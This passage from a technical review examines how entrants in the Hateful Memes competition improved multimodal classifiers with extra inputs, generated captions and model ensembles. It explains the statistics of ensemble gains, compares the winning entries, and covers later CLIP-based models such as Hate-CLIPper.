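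Lippe and colleagues used 97 of the 9,000 classes in the YOLO9000 detector as labels, including "Muslimah", "revolver" and "amputee". With these labels, the development score of their fifteen combined models barely changed (80.65 and 80.67), and the test score fell from 79.06 to 78.21. The labels were noisy. The detector labeled memes about Black people and Muslims with a range of nationalities, such as Nigerian, Ugandan or Ethiopian, and it missed guns, missiles and wheelchairs in several images.

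Gao and colleagues searched the meme texts for slurs, profanity and words connected with protected groups. The results correlate strongly with the labels. Of the training memes with none of these categories of words, 23% are hateful, compared with 42% of those with one category and 74% of those with two. The team added this information when combining its models, but it did not improve performance. The transformers already process the same words, and the unseen test set contains no memes that are hateful through their text alone.

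Lippe and colleagues also failed to improve UNITER by training it on other text collections. They alternated batches of memes with batches from a corpus of about 45,000 social media posts, which the model had to judge for offensiveness or target, and its score on the development set dropped. Training it to recognise emotions in 58,000 Reddit comments did not help either.

### Captions written by a program

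A captioning program can describe the picture in a sentence, which gives the transformer the picture's content as text, the form it handles best. Sandulescu adapted the way UNITER handles NLVR2, where each statement is paired with two photographs, by pairing each meme's picture with two texts. UNITER processes the picture once with the meme's own text and once with the generated caption. An additional attention layer lets each half draw on the other, and the classifier uses both. On the seen test memes, the AUROC rose from 74.14 to 75.29, while accuracy fell from 68.7% to 68.3%. The method did not help VL-BERT or VLP, another single-stream model.

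Blaier and colleagues added the caption as a second piece of text, and every model they tried improved on the test memes. VisualBERT went from 71.4 to 72.9 and ViLBERT from 70.0 to 72.6. ViLBERT's gain was larger on the development memes, at 5.9 points. Text-only models gained far more on the test memes, because the caption is their only information about the picture. BERT rose from 65.1 to 70.7, and RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT, from 65.8 to 72.4.

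These results do not contradict Sandulescu's, because the two teams used different models and ways of adding captions. Blaier and colleagues found that UNITER itself gained little from captions. Joining it to a RoBERTa trained with captions raised its test score from 78.68 to 78.90. On the development memes, that combination scored 78.29, but joining UNITER to a RoBERTa trained without captions gave 78.04.

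The captions are often wrong. The program described a pig as a cow, which still led to the right classification, perhaps because "cow" can also be an insult. It described a shoe coming out of the ocean as a dog with a frisbee, and VisualBERT then missed a hateful meme that it had detected without the caption.

Large multimodal models now write much fuller descriptions, but how a classifier uses them still matters. *IntMeme*, the system in *Demystifying Hateful Content* (2025), processes a generated interpretation and the meme in separate encoders, and scored about two points higher than a model that received both as one input. Adding descriptions can also lower the score, as *Improving Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Exploiting LMM-Generated Knowledge* (2025) shows on PrideMM, where 489 memes have texts longer than the 77 tokens that CLIP's text encoder accepts. The score fell when the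 model used an encoder that accepts the whole text, probably because the descriptions repeated information already in the longer text.

### Pretraining again on the memes

Pretraining on data that resembles the task tends to help, so a team could repeat the pretraining tasks on the memes before fine-tuning on the labels. Muennighoff did this with MLM for VisualBERT and with MLM and ITM for Oscar. *Outline to reproduce the ROC-AUC score on Hateful Memes*, the instructions that accompany the code, omits this step for UNITER. Lippe and colleagues tried it on UNITER with MLM, ITM and region-feature regression, and found no improvement.

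The two teams may not disagree, because Muennighoff does not report scores both with and without the step. If the step did help VisualBERT, the reason could be that VisualBERT was pretrained on only about half a million captions of everyday scenes and so had more to learn from memes. UNITER was pretrained on 9.6 million pairs, many of them from the web, and 8,500 memes add less than 0.1% to that total. This explanation does not fit Oscar, which was pretrained on 6.5 million pairs. ITM also suits memes less well than captions, because a meme's text rarely describes its picture.

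Blaier and colleagues offer the clearest measurement of the effect of this adaptation, though for a text-only model. RoBERTa with captions scored 70.9 on the test memes without further pretraining, 71.1 after MLM on the meme texts alone, and 72.4 after MLM on meme texts paired with their captions. Most of the gain therefore came from training the model to relate a meme's words to a description of its picture.

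Pretraining on the memes cannot replace the original pretraining. When Gao and colleagues gave UNITER a different set of BERT weights and pretrained it on the memes for eight passes with ITM and MLM, it scored 70.2 on the test set, compared with 79.0 for the ordinary UNITER.

### More memes

Velioglu and Rose enlarged the training set with memes from Memotion, a collection of 14,000 memes labelled for humour, sarcasm and offensiveness. They first treated its "very offensive" and "hateful offensive" memes as hateful and its "not offensive" ones as harmless, but the score did not improve. They thought most of the labels were wrong, so they picked 328 memes that resembled Facebook AI's and relabelled them by hand. They also added the 100 memes that are in the seen development set but not in the unseen one, which brought the additions to 428, or 5% more training data. They kept these memes in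 the final system but did not report their effect separately.

Sandulescu filtered and balanced MMHS150K, a collection of 150,000 tweets with images, down to 16,000. The large VL-BERT was trained on these for four epochs and then on the Hateful Memes data for another four, but it scored lower than most of the other models. The tweets were collected by searching for hateful keywords, so their hatefulness lies mainly in the words. Training on them would strengthen a model's tendency to judge memes by their text alone, which the benign confounders expose.

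The development memes are a better source of training data, because a larger share of them depends on both picture and text. Lippe and colleagues added half of the seen development set to the training data of each of their fifteen models. The score on the seen test memes was 79.07 with the added memes and 79.06 without them.

### Region features and other details of the input

A pretrained model's projection matrix is trained on region features from a particular detector, and another detector may arrange the same information quite differently. Lippe and colleagues therefore extracted their own features with the detector that each model had used in pretraining, instead of using those that Facebook AI supplied with the dataset. The argument is sound, but they did not measure how much difference this made.

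ERNIE-ViL's original training also used hand-drawn boxes. The memes have none, so Muennighoff substituted a second set of detected boxes. Muennighoff also changed the type embedding in VisualBERT, which originally gave words and regions the same type. Giving regions a separate type, trained from scratch, raised the AUROC by 1.2 points. This gain is as large as most of those from added knowledge, though the change involved only a few hundred weights.

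Using more image regions did not improve UNITER's test scores on memes. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the model with 36, 50 and 72 regions per image and got scores of 79.0, 78.5 and 78.8. Training took about 3.2 hours with 36 regions and 4.3 hours with 72.

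## Why combining several models raises the score

Sandulescu trained UNITER with generated captions several times, using different random seeds, and averaged the scores. This raised the AUROC on the seen test set from 75.29 to 76.81, a larger gain than adding the captions had produced. Averaging helps because models with equal AUROCs often make different mistakes, but it doesn't correct mistakes that all the models share.

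### How much noise an average removes

A fine-tuned model gives hateful memes a range of scores. Here, its error on a meme is the difference between that meme's score and the model's average score for memes with the same label. Some of the error comes from the meme, which may be hard for every model, and some comes from chance differences in training, such as the order of the examples. The variance s² is the average of the squared errors.

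Suppose that M models have errors with the same variance, and that the errors of any two models have the correlation ρ. (It is 1 if the errors always rise and fall together and 0 if they are unrelated.) The error of the averaged score is the sum of the M errors divided by M. Squaring that sum produces M products of an error with itself, which average s², and M(M − 1) products of two different models' errors, which average ρs². The variance of the averaged score is therefore

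[M s² + M(M − 1) ρs²] / M² = ρs² + (1 − ρ)s² / M

*Random Forests*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, uses this formula to explain why averaging many decision trees has a limited benefit. Adding models shrinks only the second term and leaves the first, ρs², unchanged.

With 15 models and ρ = 0.8, the variance is 0.8 + 0.2/15, or 0.81 of a single model's. With ρ = 0.5 it is 0.53. These figures translate into AUROC if the scores of hateful and harmless memes follow two bell curves of equal width. Averaging equally good models then narrows both curves and leaves the distance between their centres unchanged. For models that each have an AUROC of 75, the results are:

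| Models averaged | Variance left, ρ = 0.8 | AUROC | Variance left, ρ = 0.5 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 75.0 | 1.00 | 75.0 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 76.9 | 0.60 | 80.8 |
| 15 | 0.81 | 77.3 | 0.53 | 82.2 |
| no limit | 0.80 | 77.5 | 0.50 | 83.0 |

The diversity of the models limits how much combining them can raise the score, and adding models after the first few helps little. When the correlation between models is ρ = 0.8, going from 5 models to 15 adds 0.4 points. Five models with ρ = 0.5 score 3.9 points higher than five with ρ = 0.8.

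On the same assumptions, Lippe and colleagues' gain from ten UNITER models (78.04 to 79.81 on the development memes) corresponds to a ρ of about 0.84, and even an unlimited number of such models would reach only about 80.0. The estimate is rough, partly because the team had fitted the averaging weights to the same 500 memes. One would expect a high correlation, though. According to a Carnegie Mellon lecture, if a quirk of the original data leads one model to overestimate something, models trained on resampled versions of that data probably make the same mistake.

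### Two models and four memes

A very small example can show the same effect. Two models score two hateful and two harmless memes:

| Meme | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Hateful 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| Harmless 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Harmless 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

Suppose two models each score two hateful memes and two harmless ones, which gives four hateful-harmless pairs to rank. Model A ranks the second hateful meme below the first harmless one and gets the other three pairs right, so its AUROC is 0.75. Model B also has an AUROC of 0.75, but it ranks the first hateful meme below the second harmless one. Each model gets its one pair wrong by a narrow margin, and the other model gets that pair right by a wide margin. Averaging their scores therefore ranks all four pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 1.0.

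If we replace B with a model C that scores the four memes 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2, the averages become 0.85, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.15. C's AUROC is also 0.75, but it makes the same mistake as A, so the second hateful meme still ranks below the first harmless one. Changing the weights cannot help, because when both models put a pair in the wrong order, any weighted average of their scores does too.

Mistakes that all models share are common in other fields. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 language models and found that, on open-ended mathematics, coding and science questions, every model failed on some of the same items. No method of choosing among the models' answers can get those items right. Estimates based on the correlation between pairs of models were too low, by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3, for the share of such items. Meme classifiers could likewise all miss the same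 group of memes even if their ρ is moderate.

### Why two runs of the same training differ

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained several copies of one network on the same data, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. The ensemble averaged the copies' probabilities with equal weight. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the error rate was 22.2% for one network, 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten, so five networks gave 88% of the improvement from ten. The variance formula gives 89%, although it describes squared errors, not wrong answers. Ensembles of five are still common, according to the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026).

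Two such copies can disagree even though they have the same design and the same data. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared networks from separate runs with snapshots from different moments of one run, and found that predictions differed much more between separate runs. On images unlike the training data, the divergence between predictions (0 if they are identical) was 0.384 for separate runs and 0.153 within one run. Fort and colleagues conclude that training from different starting weights leads to different solutions that fit the data about equally well. The order of the examples also contributed to the differences, but less than the starting weights.

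*Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) offers a theory of why averaging networks with different starting weights raises the score. A car in a photograph usually shows headlights, wheels and windows, and any one of these is enough to recognise it. In the paper's simplest example, each class has two such features, with 80% of its images showing both, 10% only the first and 10% only the second. A network soon learns one feature for each class, and its starting weights determine which. That feature is enough to classify 90% of the training images. The network then memorises the other 10%, which are too few to teach it the second feature, so it scores 100% in training but 90% on new images. Another network may learn the other feature, so averaging the outputs of enough networks uses both.

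Their experiments fit this account. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, single networks of one design averaged 71.7% accuracy, and ten of them together reached 76.9%. The single networks' accuracies differed by only about 0.4 points, so the ensemble was not making up for a few badly trained members. Allen-Zhu and Li take this small spread as evidence that ensembles do not work by reducing variance. But the variance formula concerns the scores of individual memes, which can vary a lot between models of equal quality, so it is compatible with the theory. Models A and B above, for example, have identical AUROCs and still disagree about every meme.

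The larger number of parameters in an ensemble of ten networks does not seem to explain its gain by itself, since Allen-Zhu and Li trained the sum of ten networks as a single large one and reached an accuracy of only 68.9%. The result is different for simpler models that keep a fixed set of random features and train only the final layer. In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) prove that if these models have more parameters than the data require, an ensemble of them generalises almost exactly like one larger model. Allen-Zhu and Li found much the same for models of this kind, where training the sum directly even beat averaging. Both results suggest that an ensemble has an advantage over a larger model only if its members learn their own features.

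Distillation can also teach one network much of what an ensemble has learned, by training it on the ensemble's output probabilities instead of the labels. The ensemble might give a car whose headlights resemble a cat's eyes a small probability of "cat", which teaches the network about a feature that the label "car" leaves out. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, distillation raised a single network's accuracy to 73.7%, about 40% of the way to the ensemble's accuracy.

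Hateful memes probably fit the theory less well than cars do, because the benign confounders remove many of the redundant features. Models may still differ in how they connect a meme's text with its image.

### Sources of diversity

Meme classifiers also differ from these networks because they do not start from random weights. Every run of the base UNITER starts from the same published weights, and the seed changes only the small new output layer, the order of the memes and the dropout. In *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023) compared image-classification ensembles of five networks that started from the same pretrained network with ensembles of five that each started from a separately pretrained one. Separate pretraining raised accuracy from 85.7% to 86.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 62.2% to 64.7% on a set of photographs of scenes. Training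 more aggressively, to push the networks further from their common starting point, made them lose the benefits of pretraining.

Entrants in the competition varied their models in five ways:

| What differs | Example |
|---|---|
| Random seed | Sandulescu reran one UNITER with different seeds |
| Data fold | Lippe and colleagues trained 10 to 30 models, each without a different part of the training memes |
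| Architecture | Muennighoff combined VisualBERT, Oscar, UNITER and two sizes of ERNIE-ViL |
| Pretraining corpus | Muennighoff also used ERNIE-ViL weights with further training on VCR's film scenes |
| Detector features | Muennighoff used detectors trained with and without object attributes, and different numbers of boxes |

Ensembles appear to gain more from differences in pretraining than from differences in fine-tuning. Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning*, tested this on 19 image tasks with only 1,000 labelled examples each. A single network averaged 70.6%, an ensemble that varied only the seed reached 74.9%, and one that varied the fine-tuning settings reached 75.6%. An ensemble of networks with different pretraining reached 76.8%. Most of the gain came from varying the seed, the simplest method, and different pretraining added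 about two points.

Combining published meme models provides such differences without new pretraining. But the models are not fully independent, since most started from BERT and several trained on Conceptual Captions. Two results from the competition suggest modest benefits. Sandulescu's average of a VL-BERT and a UNITER scored 0.2 points below an ensemble of UNITERs alone, though the two ensembles may have had different numbers of members. Lippe and colleagues combined three groups of UNITER models, one with the standard loss, one with the margin ranking loss and one with extra object labels, and expected their errors to differ. The combination scored 79.13 on the test set, compared with 78.98 for the standard-loss group alone.

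Studies of language models disagree about whether related models make more similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors correlate more strongly between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and also between more accurate models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on rough numerical estimates and found no clear difference between related and unrelated ones. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.64 to 0.83, depending on the method. With correlations that high, averaging 15 equally noisy models would leave 66% to 84% of a single model's error variance.

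With 15 folds, each model trains on 14 parts of the data and shares 13 of them with any other model, so the models see mostly the same memes. Leaving out more data would make the models more different but also weaker. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried bagging, in which each network trains on examples drawn at random with replacement and so sees only about 63% of the distinct ones, but this made the ensembles worse. Training the members together and rewarding them for disagreeing can also fail because, according to *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025), they may learn to differ in ways that don't improve their performance on new data.

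### Rules for combining the scores

The plain mean works best when all models spread their scores similarly over the 0-to-1 scale. Suppose model B's scores fall in a narrow range, with the four memes getting 0.53, 0.58, 0.52 and 0.54. Their order is unchanged and B's AUROC is still 0.75, but the averages with A are now 0.715, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.32. Because A's scores vary much more than B's, they largely determine the order of the averages. The second hateful meme is again below the first harmless one, and the AUROC of the average falls from 1.0 to 0.75.

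Rank averaging avoids this by replacing each score with its rank among that model's scores. With 1 as the lowest score and 4 as the highest, A ranks the four memes 4, 2, 3 and 1. B ranks them 2, 4, 1 and 3, whether or not its scores are squeezed. Both hateful memes average 3 and both harmless ones average 2, so the AUROC is 1.0. However, ranks ignore how far apart two scores are. A new meme also has no rank until the program compares it with others, which is easy in a competition with a fixed test set but requires a reference collection elsewhere.

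Power averaging usually raises each model's score to a power such as 2 before taking the mean. Suppose two models give one meme scores of 0.9 and 0.1 and another meme 0.5 and 0.5. Both memes have a plain mean of 0.5, but after squaring, the first has a mean of 0.41 and the second 0.25, so the meme with one high score ranks above the meme with two middling ones. This could help if only one of the models recognises a person or a symbol, but it also gives more influence to a model's confident false alarms.

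In a majority vote, each model labels a meme hateful or harmless, and the more common label wins. If three models are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the vote is right about 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). Correlated errors reduce the gain, and *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows that when models are equally correlated, the error of the best combination need not approach zero as more models are added. A vote can even do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4%. When models were wrong, they usually chose the same wrong option. Votes also suit AUROC poorly because three models can produce only four different vote counts, so many memes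 tie.

The remaining rules give each model its own weight. The weights are usually zero or more and add up to 1, so the possible choices form a simplex, which is a triangle for three models and its higher-dimensional equivalent for more. AUROC changes only when two memes swap places in the ranking, so ordinary gradient-based training can't optimise it directly. Simplex optimisation divides the space of weights into smaller pieces, computes the AUROC at points in them and searches the promising pieces more closely. Muennighoff first averaged three to five runs of each model, then applied plain, rank and power averaging as well as simplex optimisation to the results.

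Lippe and colleagues used an evolutionary search that began with 512 sets of weights. In each generation, the search picked small groups of sets at random and kept the best from each. It then mixed the weights of the selected sets and added small random changes. After 100 generations, the team took the set with the highest AUROC on the 500 development memes.

### Fitting weights to 500 memes

Choosing the best of a handful of models by development score already inflates the winner's score, and a search like this compares tens of thousands of weightings. Suppose 20 weightings are equally good, but their development scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest of the 20 scores will on average be about 0.9 points too high. The plain mean avoids this problem because it has no weights to fit.

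In Lippe and colleagues' results, going from 15 fold models to 30 raised the development score from 80.65 to 81.36 but lowered the score on the seen test memes from 79.06 to 78.98. With a correlation of 0.84, the variance formula leaves room for a gain of less than 0.1 points, a tenth of the gain on the development memes. Each of the 30 models had trained on slightly more data than the 15 had, but that should have raised the test score as well. The search probably fit the 15 additional weights to peculiarities of the development memes.

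Mustafa and colleagues had a similar problem when they chose ensemble members with 200 validation images. Giving the procedure more candidates slightly lowered test accuracy. Having fewer weights reduces the risk, and Muennighoff's procedure needs only five, one for each averaged model. Another weakness is that it sets the weights using models trained without the development memes, then applies them to models trained with those memes to produce the final test scores.

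Even a small gain was worthwhile for entrants, because neighbouring places among the five prize winners were on average little more than a point apart, about as much as an ensemble typically adds. The ranking also did not depend on accuracy or on how many models an entry used. When Sandulescu's ensemble raised the AUROC by 1.5 points on the seen test memes, accuracy fell from 68.3% to 66.6%, possibly because averaging moved some hateful memes below the cut-off. For example, a hateful meme with scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3 from three models averages 0.43, so it is classed as harmless at a cut-off of 0.5 even if it now ranks above most harmless memes.

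## The winning ensembles and how later single models compare

All five prize winners combined several models, and their highest and lowest AUROCs on the 2,000 unseen test memes differ by five points. The table gives the results from the competition report by Kiela and colleagues. Velioglu and Rose competed as HateDetectron, and Lippe and colleagues as Kingsterdam.

| Place | Entry | AUROC | Accuracy | Accuracy with the best cut-off (estimate) |
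|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zhu | 0.845 | 73.2% | 78% |
| 2 | Muennighoff | 0.831 | 69.5% | 77% |
| 3 | HateDetectron | 0.811 | 76.5% | 75% |
| 4 | Kingsterdam | 0.805 | 73.9% | 75% |
| 5 | Sandulescu | 0.794 | 74.3% | 74% |

If the entries were ranked by accuracy, HateDetectron would be first and Sandulescu second, while the winner and the runner-up would drop to fourth and fifth. The runner-up classified only 140 more memes correctly than a program that labels every meme harmless would.

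The last column shows the estimated accuracy of each ranking with the best possible cut-off. The estimate assumes, as in earlier examples, that the scores of hateful and harmless memes follow two bell curves of equal width. By this estimate, the two leading entries lost about 5 and 7 points of accuracy because of badly placed cut-offs, and the other three lost little or nothing. HateDetectron did better than its estimate, so the assumption is only roughly right. The prizes depended on AUROC alone, so entrants had no reason to care about the cut-off.

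Muennighoff attributes the low accuracy to the focus on ranking. If the final scores came from rank averaging, one of the rules used in that entry, it would have this effect. Ranks are spread evenly over the scale, so a cut-off in the middle labels half of the memes hateful. That is the right share for the seen test set, where the ensemble reached an accuracy of 75.4%. In the unseen set, only 750 of 2,000 memes are hateful, so labelling 1,000 of them hateful produces at least 250 false positives, however good the ranking is.

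### What each team combined

Zhu combined VL-BERT, UNITER, VILLA and ERNIE-ViL. VILLA differs from UNITER only in its training, so the four models represent three designs. Zhu included ERNIE-ViL partly to make the predictions more diverse. VL-BERT also received the entity, race and gender labels described earlier. Zhu's report gives neither the number of trained models nor the rule for combining them, and its separate tests of the labels and of UNITER's matching layer use only the 500 seen development memes. The report therefore doesn't show how much of the 0.845 came from the extra inputs and how much from combining models.

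Muennighoff's ensemble has 19 trained models of five kinds: VisualBERT, Oscar, UNITER, and the base and large versions of ERNIE-ViL. The ERNIE-ViL results varied from run to run, so Muennighoff averaged five runs of each version. Muennighoff then combined the averages for the five kinds using the plain, rank and power averaging and the simplex optimisation described above, and leaves getting the same result with fewer runs to later work.

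For HateDetectron, Velioglu and Rose used a single architecture, VisualBERT. They trained many models with different training settings, ranked them by AUROC on the 540 unseen development memes and kept the best 27, a number they call arbitrary. These models' AUROCs ranged from 73.68 to 75.21, and their majority vote determined each meme's label.

A majority vote alone gives too few distinct scores for a good AUROC, so Velioglu and Rose give each meme the highest probability from any of the 27 models if the majority calls it hateful, and the lowest otherwise. For example, a meme that gets 0.51 from 14 models and 0.05 from the other 13 is called hateful and scores 0.51. A meme that gets 0.99 from 13 models and 0.45 from the other 14 is called harmless and scores 0.45, so it ranks below the first meme even though its average is 0.71 and the first meme's is 0.29. The rule makes every score depend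 on one extreme model. A plain average of the same models may well have ranked the memes better, but Velioglu and Rose do not report one.

They explain the gain from voting by comparing the models to experts, one of whom might be good at detecting hate against women and another at detecting hate against a religion. That is plausible, but they give no results by target group to support it.

Kingsterdam used only the base UNITER and submitted three ensembles to the final phase. Lippe and colleagues give their AUROCs on both test sets:

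| Submission | Test, seen | Test, unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 30 fold models, plus groups with margin ranking loss and with extra object labels | 79.13 | 80.33 |
| the same, plus three groups of 15 with other seeds and batch sizes | 79.10 | 80.40 |
| 15 fold models that also trained on half of the seen development memes | 79.07 | 80.53 |

If the groups with the ranking loss and the object labels had 15 models each, as in the team's earlier tests, the submissions contained 60, 105 and 15 models. The smallest did best on the unseen memes and worst on the seen ones, by margins of at most 0.2 points. Lippe and colleagues credit its lead on the unseen memes to the development memes, because more of those depend on picture and text together. A lead this small could also be due to chance. Either way, the extra 45 or 90 models brought no measurable improvement.

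Sandulescu entered the ensemble described earlier, an average of large UNITERs that differed only in their random seeds. The rival submission, an average of one large VL-BERT and one large UNITER, shows that development scores can be misleading. It scored 3.5 points lower than the UNITER ensemble on the development memes (75.94 to 79.39) but only 0.2 lower on the unseen test memes.

### How much combining added

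Three of the teams published scores for both a single model and an ensemble on the same memes, the comparison needed to measure how much ensembling helped. A fourth reported only the gain.

| Team | Memes | Single model | Ensemble | Gain in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff | test, seen | 80.59 (best of five kinds) | 82.52 (19 models) | 1.9 |
| Lippe and colleagues | development, seen | 78.04 | 79.81 (10 models) | 1.8 |
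| Sandulescu | test, seen | 75.29 | 76.81 | 1.5 |
| Velioglu and Rose | not stated | – | 27 models | 2.5 |

The gains from combining models are similar, at 1.5 to 2.5 points. The larger difference in Velioglu and Rose's results table, from 75.21 to 81.08, does not measure this gain because the lower score comes from the development memes and the higher one from the unseen test memes. Kingsterdam's rise of almost four points on the seen test set also includes the effect of the changes to the sampling and the loss described earlier. The team's gains soon ended beyond ten models, with scores of 79.06 for 15 folds and 78.98 for 30.

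Muennighoff's best single model is a demanding baseline for the ensemble, since the other four kinds of model scored between 75.75 and 78.65. The ensemble scored 4.7 points above the five-model average of 77.9. Under the bell-curve assumption, that gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between the models' errors, compared with the 0.84 estimated above for UNITERs that differ only in their training folds. The true correlation is probably somewhat higher, because the ensemble could give more weight to its best member. Even so, the comparison suggests that different architectures and pretraining made the models' mistakes more varied than different folds did.

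How a team fine-tuned its models mattered more than combining them. UNITER alone scored 78.65 on the seen test memes for Muennighoff, 74.73 for Lippe and colleagues and 74.14 for Sandulescu. The 4.5-point gap between the highest and lowest scores is about three times the gain Sandulescu got from averaging seeds. Muennighoff's figure may already average several runs, and Sandulescu used the large UNITER where Lippe and colleagues used the base one, but neither difference seems likely to explain the whole gap.

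The best available evidence of how much the added inputs helped is the gap between first and second place. Muennighoff came within 1.4 points of Zhu without any labels for entities, race or gender. If the two ensembles were otherwise about equally good, the labels and the reused matching layer together added a point or two, about as much as combining models usually adds. Nobody has tested that assumption.

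Most later papers report scores on the seen test set, while the winning 0.845 was scored on the unseen one. Three winners scored their ensembles on both sets, and all three did better on the unseen set: Sandulescu by 2.6 points, Lippe and colleagues by 1.5 and Muennighoff by 0.6. The ensembles were not always identical in the two phases, but a later model's seen score should still be compared with Muennighoff's 0.8252 on the same memes rather than with the winning score.

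### Multiplying CLIP's two vectors

In 2022, a single model passed that mark. *Hate-CLIPper* (Kumar and Nandakumar, 2022) used CLIP, whose image and text networks OpenAI had trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, about forty times as many as UNITER was trained on. Kumar and Nandakumar froze both networks and trained only a small classifier on top, which took about half an hour on one graphics processor. The system needs no object detector or outside labels.

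CLIP gives one vector for the picture and one for the text, and the classifier has to combine them. The obvious way is to join the two end to end. Kumar and Nandakumar instead multiply them, which suits the task for a reason that the tumbleweed example makes plain. Adding a text score to an image score could not separate the four memes in that example. Now let the sentence count as +1 if it contains "love" and −1 if it contains "hate", and let the photograph count as +1 for the crowd and −1 for the tumbleweed:

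| | Tumbleweed (−1) | Crowd (+1) |
|---|---|---|
| "Love" (+1) | −1, mean | +1, harmless |
| "Hate" (−1) | +1, harmless | −1, mean |

The product is negative for both mean memes and positive for both harmless ones, so a single multiplication solves what no sum could.

Hate-CLIPper first passes CLIP's image and text vectors each through a trainable layer, which gives two vectors of 1,024 numbers. Cross-fusion then multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, and a classifier on the resulting products, about a million of them, needs 1.1 billion weights. Align-fusion multiplies only the numbers in the same position, so it has 1,024 products and needs a few million weights. Kumar and Nandakumar compared both with simpler ways of combining the same CLIP vectors. The scores are AUROCs, and the layers are those of the classifier before its output.

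| Combination | Layers | Development, seen | Test, seen | Trainable weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| joined end to end | 1 | 76.72 | 79.87 | 3.9 million |
| joined end to end | 5 | 78.60 | 83.80 | 8.1 million |
| weighted by attention, then joined | 5 | 79.51 | 83.35 | 8.7 million |
| cross-fusion | 1 | 82.62 | 85.12 | 1.1 billion |
| align-fusion | 1 | 81.18 | 85.46 | 2.9 million |
| align-fusion | 3 | 81.55 | 85.80 | 5.0 million |

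Joining the vectors end to end alone beat Muennighoff's 19 models on the same memes, 83.80 to 82.52. Most of the progress since 2020 therefore came from CLIP's pretraining, and multiplying them added about two points. Kumar and Nandakumar conclude more broadly that combining words and regions early, as VisualBERT does, suits captions better than memes. Their evidence is the ten-point gap between VisualBERT and Hate-CLIPper. That comparison cannot separate the effect of the combining method from the effect of the pretraining data, which differ in size by a factor of hundreds between the two models.

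The headline figure of 85.8 is also slightly favourable because it is the best test score among several variants. The variant with the best development score, cross-fusion with one layer, scored 85.12 on the test memes. This difference does not affect the comparison with the ensembles.

Starting from CLIP does not guarantee a good result. In *GatedCLIP*, Guo, Zhang and Zeng (2026) froze a smaller version of CLIP and trained about 350,000 weights on top. For each meme, their network computes a gate g between 0 and 1, then adds the image vector weighted by g to the text vector weighted by 1 − g. The gate averaged 0.68 for memes whose hate was mainly visible in the picture and 0.35 for those whose hate was in the words. On the 500 seen development memes, the model reached an accuracy of 59% and an AUROC of only 0.66, while every variant of Hate-CLIPper had an AUROC above 0.80.

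Guo and colleagues present GatedCLIP's 0.66 as a large improvement over a CLIP baseline at 0.49, but that baseline is suspiciously weak. It averages the image and text vectors and applies one linear layer, which amounts to adding an image score and a text score. Late fusion also adds two scores, and it reached 0.65 on the same development memes in Facebook AI's tests, so the baseline's chance-level score more likely comes from a problem in training than from the limits of CLIP. The smaller CLIP cannot fully explain the 0.66 either, since Kumar and Nandakumar report the same pattern of results with a version of that size. One part of GatedCLIP's training may also work against the task by pulling the image and text vectors together for every meme, although a mismatch between picture and text is often what makes a meme hateful.

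### Training on the nearest neighbours

Confounders, harmless memes that share a picture or a sentence with a hateful one, remained difficult for Hate-CLIPper. Mei, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning* that the model gives the two memes very similar vectors because of this overlap, which makes them hard for a classifier to separate.

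Their method trains a further network on top of a frozen Hate-CLIPper to pull such pairs apart. For each training meme, the program searches the whole training set for two neighbours: the most similar meme with the same label and the most similar one with the opposite label, which is often the confounder. It also uses the opposite-label memes in the current batch. If g is the meme's vector, g⁺ the neighbour with the same label and G⁻ the set of all the opposite-label memes, the loss is

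L = −log [ e^sim(g, g⁺) / (e^sim(g, g⁺) + Σ e^sim(g, g⁻)) ]

where the sum runs over G⁻ and sim is the cosine similarity. Take a meme with one opposite-label neighbour. If its similarity to that neighbour is 0.9 and its similarity to the same-label one is 0.7, the loss is 0.80. If training reverses the picture, so that the similarities are 0.1 and 0.9, the loss falls to 0.37. The program adds this loss to the ordinary cross-entropy, and it recomputes the vectors of all training memes after each pass so that the search keeps up with the network.

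Kingsterdam's margin ranking loss had a similar aim but lowered the scores. Mei and colleagues blame its randomly chosen partners, which are usually so different that a network learns little from telling them apart. Their own loss raised the AUROC from 85.5 to 87.0 and accuracy from 76.0% to 78.8%, which supports this explanation, although they also started from much better vectors. They probably used the seen test set, since their rerun of Hate-CLIPper came within 0.3 points of its published score on that set.

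The trained vectors also allow classification by a vote among similar memes. The program finds the K training memes closest to a new one, counts each as +1 if hateful and −1 if harmless, multiplies each by its similarity, and applies the σ function to the sum. With two hateful neighbours at 0.9 and 0.8 and a harmless one at 0.7, the sum is 1.0 and the score 0.73. This vote reached an AUROC of 86.7, close to the trained classifier's 87.0, but only 84.6 with vectors trained without the new loss. With this method, a moderator can add newly labelled memes to the collection without retraining anything.

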